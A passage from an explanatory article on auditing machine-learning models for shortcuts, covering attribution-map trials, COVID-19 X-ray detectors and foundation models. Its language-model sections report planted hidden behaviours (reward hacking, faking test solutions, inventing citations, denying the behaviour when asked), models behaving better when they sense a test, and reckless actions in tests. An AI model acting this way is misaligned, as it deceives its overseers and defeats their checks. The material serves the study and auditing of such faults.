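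The method for reducing a word's gradient to one score mattered just as much. The gradient is a list of numbers, one for each entry in the word's embedding. The top row of the table uses the gradient's length (the square root of the sum of its squared entries). Using the average instead lowered BERT's precision to 0.34–0.46, because positive and negative entries cancel. For a gradient of (3, −3), the length is 4.2 and the average is 0. Bastings and colleagues think this explains why another team, which used averages, found single planted words only 12–13% of the time.

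Precision also may not show how far down a ranking an auditor must read to find every planted word. On one of the toxicity tests with the LSTM, gradient size and the plain average had similar precision, at 0.56 and 0.60. But finding both planted words would have meant reading to the 13th word on average in one ranking and to the 21st in the other.

The figures for BERT are the best in these trials, but they come from favourable conditions. Every test example contained the shortcut, whereas an auditor may look at many examples that don't. The planted words were also meaningless tokens. Anyone who saw "#0" at the top of several maps would probably become suspicious, but they might accept "never" or a film director's name as a reasonable clue. Each result comes from a single trained model.

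Interpretability methods are worth testing before the audit. The developer can plant a few words as shortcuts in a copy of the training data, train the same kind of network on it, and keep whichever method ranks those words highest. This requires an extra round of training, which is reasonable for BERT but expensive for a large language model.

### Clinicians with a biased assistant

A good map also has to change what its user does. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, a randomised study with deliberately biased models. According to The Hospitalist, hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states took part between April 2022 and January 2023. The researchers assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone.

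Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was the cause. According to Physician's Weekly (2023), two of the nine came without an AI prediction, to measure how well the clinicians did on their own.

Jabbour and colleagues found that accuracy rose by 4.4% from this baseline when clinicians saw an ordinary model's predictions with explanations. It fell by 11.3% from the baseline when they saw the biased models' predictions, and adding explanations did not mitigate the harm. These explanations showed the fault by highlighting irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

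The clinicians were diagnosing patients under normal assumptions about their tools, and nobody had asked them to look for a fault in the model. An auditor looking for faults with hundreds of maps might do better. But this trial is direct evidence against relying on explanations to help doctors catch a shortcut after deployment, as some hospitals may hope to do.

Explanations may add little even when a model is sound. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw an AI prediction, and to 88.5% when they also saw a SmoothGrad map, but the second increase was not statistically significant. The review also describes a trial with 118 non-experts, who trusted and understood counterfactual images more than LIME or LRP maps. Trust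 is a poor measure of detection, because an auditor should trust a biased model less.

### Hidden behaviours in language models

Researchers have run similar trials with language models, planting a behaviour instead of a tag. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave four teams a model with a hidden *reward-hacking* objective, which made it aim for a high score from the system that grades it instead of doing the intended task. This resembles a shortcut because the model pursues something that only correlates with good work. Three of the four teams found the objective. People can therefore find an unknown planted fault in a language model, but four teams are too few to estimate the success rate precisely, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 19% to 99%.

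People also can't repeat such a game once they know the answer, so Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, replaced the teams with an AI agent. They planted 14 behaviours in copies of Llama 3.3 70B, an open language model from Meta. Examples include flattering the user, inventing citations, and faking solutions to impossible programming problems by writing in the expected test results. They trained four versions of the model for each behaviour, 56 in total. Two learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. In each pair, they trained one version more strongly not to admit the behaviour when asked.

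The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, questions a model at length and then names ten possible hidden behaviours. A run succeeds if any of the ten is right. The team ran the agent 16 times per model with each set of tools, for a total of 896 runs per set.

With an ordinary chat interface, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. Five tools gave it access to the model's internals: an SAE, two methods that push the activations in a chosen direction, a method that reads the model's tentative next word from a middle layer, and *activation oracles*, which are language models trained to describe activations in words. On models with the weaker training against admissions, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% when the models had learned from documents, but left it at about 34% when they had learned from conversations. On models with the stronger training, the tools lowered the success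 rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

Improved questioning worked better than the internal tools. In the most successful setup, which raised overall success to 58.0%, a helper model wrote many varied openings and the audited model continued them as plain text, outside the chat format. Two similar methods, in which the model wrote the user's next message or continued a reply that the helper had started, reached 53.2% and 51.6%. Without the helper, the same three techniques did no better than ordinary chat. In two thirds of the runs where plain-text continuation was available, the agent never used it.

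Plain-text continuation did best partly because of how the researchers planted the behaviours. It reached 86.6% on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training, which is closely matched by the task of continuing a text. A natural shortcut has no documents describing it. On models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 points, and the average across all tools was 22.2%.

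The internal tools did help with some behaviours, such as a bias against regulating AI that appeared only when users discussed specific laws. On one version of the model, the agent found this bias in one of 16 runs with ordinary chat and in eight with the SAE, which showed features for AI governance and criticism of government. It found the bias in 14 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two helper methods. On the model that faked programming solutions, the SAE showed features for the format of competitive programming problems, but the agent, like the clinicians, didn't draw the right conclusion from the evidence and kept asking general questions about puzzles and coding.

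Sheshadri and colleagues suggest that this gap may narrow as agents improve. That is plausible, since a stronger agent might have followed up on the programming features. But a stronger agent would also write better prompts in ordinary chat, so the internal tools could still perform worse than chat. For now, auditors of language models should start with varied prompts and use internal tools as a supplement.

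The average also depends on which behaviours the researchers chose. Using ordinary chat, the agent found a strong concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but a habit of agreeing with mistaken users in only 17. When the agent could read summaries of conversations from Petri, an automated auditing program, the figures were 37 and 41. An auditor who uses both approaches separately should find more than with either one alone.

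*AuditBench* can't measure how often an audit raises a false alarm, because every model has a planted behaviour and nine wrong guesses aren't penalised if the tenth is right. Some evidence suggests that false alarms would be common with certain tools. When the researchers pushed the activations towards honesty, the models often output confessions to faults they didn't have, and the agent's success rate fell to 22.3%. The base model may also have had faults of its own, so some guesses that counted as wrong could have been correct.

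### The trials compared

The trials measure success in different ways, so the rows below can't be ranked. "Known" means that the auditor, or the person choosing the test inputs, already knew which signal to look for.

| Trial | Method | Signal known? | Hits | Misses | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adebayo and colleagues, hand X-rays with tag | Four attribution methods | Yes | Similarity to ideal map 0.65–0.81 | Not counted | Normal model's similarity to ideal map 0.46–0.61 |
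| Adebayo and colleagues, hand X-rays with blur | Four attribution methods | Yes | Similarity to ideal map only 0.13–0.21 | Not counted | Normal and biased maps' similarity 0.47–0.51 |
| Adebayo and colleagues, three signals | TCAV | Yes | Tag and stripes | Blur | None |
| Adebayo and colleagues, three signals | TCAV on legitimate concepts | No | None | All three | Not measured |
| Adebayo and colleagues, unwarned participants | SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential images | No | No conclusive rejection; median 3 of 5 | Share of people not reported | Normal model's median 3–4, against 4 without explanations |
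| Adebayo and colleagues, warned participants | SmoothGrad, TCAV or influential images | Yes | TCAV only; median 2 of 5 | SmoothGrad and influential images; median 3 | Normal model's median 3–4, against 3 without explanations |
| *Attri-Net*, chest X-rays | Built-in picture for each diagnosis | Yes | Tag visible for cardiomegaly | None for cardiomegaly | Unclear; tag faintly visible for oedema |
| Cardozo and colleagues, simple shapes | Detector trained on explanations | Detector trained on the same signal | 57–100% of all verdicts correct | Included in the 0–43% of wrong verdicts | Included in the 0–43% of wrong verdicts |
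| Bastings and colleagues, BERT | Gradient size | Yes | 87–100% of planted words ranked at the top | 0–13% | Not measured |
| Bastings and colleagues, BERT | Gradient times input | Yes | 29–59% of planted words ranked at the top | 41–71% | Not measured |
| Jabbour and colleagues, clinicians | Image explanations | No | Not counted; no protection from biased predictions | Not counted | Not measured |
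| Auditing game of 2025 | Four human teams | No | 3 teams | 1 team | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all models | Ordinary chat | No | 35.5% of runs | 64.5% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, models trained on documents, weaker training against admissions | Five internal tools, average | No | 46.9% of runs | 53.1% | Not measured |
| Sheshadri and colleagues, all models | Plain-text continuation with a helper | No | 58.0% of runs | 42.0% | Not measured |

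## The record on real models, and what a clean result is worth

Trials with planted shortcuts give detection rates. For models that nobody tampered with, the evidence is a collection of individual cases, such as the horse classifier's copyright tag and the bird feeders in the ImageNet survey. In several of the best-documented cases, someone had reason to suspect a shortcut before anyone looked inside the model.

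### COVID-19 detectors

In 2020, many teams trained networks to recognise COVID-19 in chest X-rays and reported high accuracy. COVID-19 images were scarce, so developers often took them from one source and images without COVID-19 from another. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee rebuilt a dataset of this kind, with 408 COVID-19 X-rays from journal figures and websites and 112,120 other X-rays from the NIH. Any consistent difference between the two sources therefore predicted the diagnosis perfectly.

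The team expected trouble for this reason, according to a news article from the University of Washington's Allen School (2021). DeGrave and colleagues first tested their networks on outside data. They report areas under the curve of about 0.99 on held-out X-rays from the training sources and 0.70–0.76 on X-rays from elsewhere. Guessing scores 0.5, so the networks lost about half of their advantage over guessing, or slightly more. These figures include networks trained on a second dataset, from a single region of Spain, which the team had expected to be safer.

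They then ruled out other explanations. Simpler networks showed the same drop, and so did a version of the test that counted patients as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19.

The team ran attribution after the outside test, and Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* describes the same order. They used expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted places where radiologists don't normally look for COVID-19: the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, arrows added by journal authors, and the edges of the image.

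To confirm that the networks relied on these features, DeGrave and colleagues edited X-rays and compared each edit with 1,000 random patches of the same size. In their main example, they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image. The negative image's log odds of COVID-19 rose from −13.86 to −0.01, raising the probability from about one in a million to almost 50%. Only four of the random patches raised it more. The positive image's log odds fell from 10.00 to 4.37, which is still a confident diagnosis. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners raised the log odds by about 6.5, but the probability stayed below 1%. With a cut-off of 50%, none of these edits would have changed a diagnosis, so counting changed labels would have missed the networks' reliance on these features.

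Testing on outside data therefore revealed the problem, attribution suggested which features were responsible, and edits tested those features. Attribution also revealed a possible shortcut that the outside test could have missed. The patient's position differed between positive and negative images in both datasets, so a network could keep using it at the new hospitals and still score better for doing so. The team concluded that genuine signs of the disease accounted for only a minority of the networks' performance.

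Months earlier, Maguolo and Nanni (2020) had found strong evidence of a problem without using any interpretability tool. In *A Critic Evaluation of Methods for COVID-19 Automatic Detection from X-Ray Images*, they blacked out the centre of each X-ray, which removed most of the lungs, and trained classifiers on what was left. These classifiers performed similarly to ones trained on whole images. The data therefore contained a shortcut, which was enough to make the published test scores untrustworthy, although the experiment didn't show that a network trained on whole images would use it.

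DeGrave and colleagues studied replicas built like published models. According to the Allen School, at least one of the originals, COVID-Net, had reached several hospitals, though it is unclear whether anyone used it on patients or only for research.

### The check that COVID-Net passed

COVID-Net is also the closest documented example of false reassurance on a real model. Wang, Lin and Wong (2020) used an explanation method to check that their own network relied on relevant parts of the X-ray. They described the network as "by no means a production-ready solution".

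*COVID-Net CXR-2*, a later version, reported 96.3% accuracy and repeated the audit with an attribution tool called GSInquire. The top 8% of every image was cropped to remove printed text. According to the paper, the network relied mainly on the lungs and not on markers or imaging artifacts. Two radiologists then reviewed two of the cases and agreed that several of the highlighted areas contained visible abnormalities.

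*Automatic coronavirus disease 2019 diagnosis based on chest radiography and deep learning* (Dhont, Wolfs and Verhaegen, 2022) tested the released network on X-rays from hospitals around Valencia, 300 with COVID-19 and 300 without. The network found 41% of the COVID-19 cases, and 55% of its positive diagnoses were correct. That is about 123 cases found and 100 false positives, or 54% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. On data from the developers' own sources, it had found 77% of cases, and 99% of its positive diagnoses were correct.

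The difficulty of the Valencian data explains some of this drop. The data probably included mild cases with no visible signs, and four other networks trained on them found only 59–71% of cases, but COVID-Net did considerably worse. Dhont and colleagues could not retrain COVID-Net, so they investigated the cause by training the other four networks on its data with everything outside the lungs blacked out. The networks still did well on data from the same sources and poorly on the Valencian X-rays.

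The remaining shortcut must therefore have been inside the lungs, and Dhont and colleagues attribute it to differences in overall pixel values, such as contrast or noise. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* supports this explanation. It found that sharpness and contrast could distinguish positive from negative images in COVID-Net's dataset, but not in three datasets that medical professionals had curated.

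If COVID-Net used the same shortcut, its maps correctly showed which regions it used but couldn't show that it was responding to contrast. Nobody edited the contrast of an X-ray and measured COVID-Net's response, so this remains an inference. Dhont and colleagues also published their test a few months before the journal version of the CXR-2 audit appeared, so this is not a clear case of a shortcut being found after an audit was complete.

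The same tool did find a fault in early versions of *COVIDNet-CT*, a network for CT scans. The network's developers discovered that these versions relied on the table under the patient and on imaging artifacts. The published version relied mainly on abnormalities in the lungs. A map can show that a model relies on the table because the table has a location in the image, which contrast does not.

Few other cases of false reassurance are known, largely because they are hard to uncover. Someone has to publish the clean audit, the model has to be tested on data in which the spurious correlation breaks, and someone needs the correct diagnoses to notice the failure. Tracing the failure to a shortcut also requires access to the model, which a company that has sold it has little reason to provide. Outsiders could check COVID-Net because its developers publicly released the network, the data and the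 audit.

### Shortcuts in foundation models

A *foundation model* is a large network that developers train once on general data and others adapt to many tasks. A shortcut in such a model can pass into every classifier built on it. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) searched for shortcuts in several foundation models trained without task labels.

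Without labels, there is no score for "sick" to explain. The team instead explained why a model treats two images as similar. If $\Phi(x)$ is the list of activations that the model produces for image $x$, the similarity of two images is $\Phi(x)\cdot\Phi(x')$. Their method, BiLRP, computes an LRP map for each entry $k$ of the list and combines the maps of the two images:

$$\text{BiLRP} = \sum_k \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x)) \otimes \text{LRP}(\Phi_k(x')) .$$

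The symbol $\otimes$ means that every score in one map is multiplied by every score in the other. Suppose the list has a single entry, equal to 4 for both scans. LRP gives 3 to printed text and 1 to the lungs in one scan, and 2 to each in the other. The total similarity is 16, of which 6 comes from pairing text with text, 2 from pairing lungs with lungs, and 8 from pairing text with lungs.

The team applied BiLRP to PubMedCLIP, a model adapted to radiology images and their captions. They trained a COVID-19 classifier on its activations, using data from two sources like those in DeGrave and colleagues' study. The classifier's average accuracy over the two labels was 88.6% overall, but 75.2% on images from the more varied source. It wrongly diagnosed COVID-19 in 40% of that source's negative test images, or about ten of only 25.

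BiLRP showed that the model represented pairs of COVID-19 images as similar because both carried printed annotations. The method needed no record of each image's source, whereas finding the accuracy gap required one. But the researchers had assembled the data to imitate the early pandemic, so they began the search with a suspicion.

They got stronger evidence from ordinary photographs, because they could edit the images. CLIP, the general model from which PubMedCLIP derives, matched two photographs of garbage trucks partly by a logo in the corner. An earlier study had reported that other networks used such logos. Adding a logo to every test photograph lowered the accuracy of a truck classifier built on CLIP by 4.5 percentage points. The same edit lowered the accuracy of three other networks by at most 0.6 points, so the logo wasn't simply hiding the trucks.

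BiLRP also showed that several models compared fish photographs by the people in them. Two of these models, SimCLR and Barlow Twins, learn by matching different crops of the same photograph, and a person in the centre is often enough to match the crops. The team tested fish classifiers on photographs that contained people, with the classes rebalanced so that a person no longer helped predict the fish.

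| Model and task | Ordinary data | Changed data | Changed data after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedCLIP, COVID-19 | 88.6% | 75.2% | |
| CLIP, trucks with added logos | 85.0% | 80.5% | 85.0% |
| SimCLR, fish with people | 82.2% | 78.6% | |
| Barlow Twins, fish with people | 83.1% | 75.6% | |
| Network trained with labels, fish with people | 86.2% | 84.2% | |
| Distance-based defect detector | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
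| PatchCore defect detector | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

The network trained with labels lost 2 points on the fish, which suggests that the selected photographs were somewhat harder. If so, reliance on people explains about 5.5 of the 7.5 points that Barlow Twins lost and only 1.6 of the 3.6 that SimCLR lost. CLIP was repaired by deleting the channels in an early layer that responded most to text.

The last two rows of the table concern factory inspection and use the F1 score, which combines precision with the share of defects found. The distance-based detector compares a photograph with photographs of defect-free products and reports a defect if even the closest ones differ too much. Kauffmann and colleagues examined it because they were surprised that such a simple method scored so well. The detector's attribution maps mostly highlighted the real defects, with some weight on the background.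 When the team split the attributions into coarse and fine detail, they found that the background's share came mostly from fine detail.

They then resized the photographs with a better method that smooths out fine detail. The share of defects the detector missed rose from 4% to 26%, even though image quality had improved. Blurring every input during both training and testing almost eliminated the drop in performance. The researchers simulated this change in conditions, so the case shows only what could happen in a factory.

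Kauffmann and colleagues say they are the first to show that such shortcuts are widespread in unsupervised learning. For defect detection, at least, *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020) had already found that every detector it tested relied on the wrong features in some cases.

Recent medical evidence is more limited. In the 2026 reproducibility study, SpRAy picked out a black bar in tissue images, but the bar is only a candidate spurious feature until someone tests whether the classifier relies on it.

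### Internal checks before language models are released

Developers of large language models publish *system cards*, which report how they tested a model before release. Cues that the model is being tested are a spurious feature that can make any of these tests misleading. A model that behaves well because of such cues will pass, but it may not behave well once people use it and the cues are missing.

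Auditors can test for this by suppressing the directions that represent being tested and repeating the behavioural tests. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes such experiments, in long conversations with an auditor and in *honeypot scenarios*, which give a model a tempting opportunity to misbehave.

Anthropic reported that when it suppressed a later model's awareness of being tested, the model, Claude Opus 4.6, cooperated modestly more with misuse and with harmful instructions from the operator (quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Claude Opus 4.6*). Results on other tests changed little. Anthropic inferred that the model might be somewhat more willing to take part in misuse in real conditions than its tests had suggested.

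Anthropic also gave a more reassuring explanation. The model may recognise attempted misuse partly by suspecting a test, and it could have the same suspicion when a real user makes a harmful request. The suppressed directions would then include some of the intended feature, just as a concept vector for the hospital tag can include some of the lesion. thezvi objects that this shouldn't be hard to test. One way would be to apply the same suppression to real misuse attempts and see whether the model refuses fewer of them.

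The method can also understate the problem. According to thezvi, suppression made Opus 4.6 talk less about being tested but had less effect on its unspoken awareness.

*Evaluation Awareness*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that internal measurements detected awareness of a test in about 29% of audit scenarios. Suppressing this awareness again increased cooperation with misuse, but had limited effects on deception and power-seeking. Even with suppression, the model misbehaved less than two earlier Claude models did without it. The summary suggests that behaviour in the other 71% of scenarios is a more reliable guide. This is reasonable only if the measurements rarely miss awareness. Those scenarios may also differ in other ways from the ones the model recognised as tests.

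Internal tools can also help interpret bad behaviour that testing has already exposed. An unofficial copy of the system card in *Claude Fable 5* describes Mythos 5 sometimes taking reckless actions in tests to achieve a user's goals. Anthropic's analyses indicated that the model represented these actions as transgressive while carrying them out, which makes simple ignorance a less likely explanation.

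These findings affected how Anthropic interpreted its tests rather than what it released. The commentary *Claude Opus 4.8* reports that Anthropic noticed the model spoke about being tested more often than other recent models had, but left its overall assessment of alignment risk unchanged. The clearest cases where an internal check led to a different model are smaller ones, such as COVIDNet-CT and the repaired defect detectors.

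### Why published successes don't give a catch rate

An audit's catch rate is the share of a model's shortcuts that it finds. Nobody knows how many shortcuts ordinary models contain, and published cases include only some of the shortcuts that audits have found.

Researchers also choose which models to examine. DeGrave and colleagues picked a kind of dataset that made a shortcut almost inevitable, and Kauffmann and colleagues examined a detector whose score seemed too good. These were sensible choices for showing that a problem exists, but success on such models is weak evidence that an audit would work on a model that gives no cause for suspicion. False alarms are also missing from the record, because a team that investigates a strange map and finds nothing wrong rarely publishes the result.

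More success stories won't solve this. A hospital network or a regulator could get a usable rate by registering audits in advance, recording every result, and later testing all the models on shifted data, including those that passed. Even then, the rate would count only the shortcuts that the shifted data expose.

### What a clean audit is worth

Nobody knows what share of shortcuts an audit catches in real models, but a hypothetical example shows how much that rate matters. Suppose 30 of 100 models have a shortcut, and the audit catches half of the shortcuts and wrongly flags 20% of the sound models.

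| | Flagged | Cleared | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Has a shortcut | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| Sound | 14 | 56 | 70 |
| **Total** | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Of the 71 cleared models, 15 still have a shortcut, so a clean result lowers a buyer's risk from 30% to 21%. A flag is not conclusive either, because 14 of the 29 flagged models are sound.

In general, if a share $p$ of models have a shortcut, the audit catches a share $c$ of them, and it wrongly flags a share $f$ of sound models, then the chance that a cleared model has a shortcut is

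$$\frac{p(1-c)}{p(1-c)+(1-p)(1-f)} .$$

The next table keeps $f$ at 20% and varies the other two figures.

| Models with a shortcut before the audit | Audit catches 20% | Catches 50% | Catches 80% | Catches 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 6% | 3% | 1% |
| 30% | 30% | 21% | 10% | 3% |
| 60% | 60% | 48% | 27% | 9% |

When the audit catches 20% of flawed models, it also flags 20% of sound ones, so a clean result doesn't change how likely a model is to be flawed. The buyer therefore needs the auditor to report the false-alarm rate as well as the catch rate.

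How likely a shortcut is before the audit matters as much as how good the audit is. If all the positive images come from one source and all the negative ones from another, the model probably has a shortcut, and even if it passes a mediocre audit, the chance that it has one may still be about even. A buyer can therefore learn more from the history of the data than from the audit.

A second audit helps only if it can catch what the first one missed. If it has the same error rates and its mistakes are independent, the risk among models that pass both audits falls from 21% to about 14%. If both audits use attribution maps and the shortcut is image contrast, the second will probably miss it too, and the risk will stay near 21%. After a clean set of maps, an auditor would learn more from editing the contrast or testing the model on X-rays from another hospital than from computing more maps.
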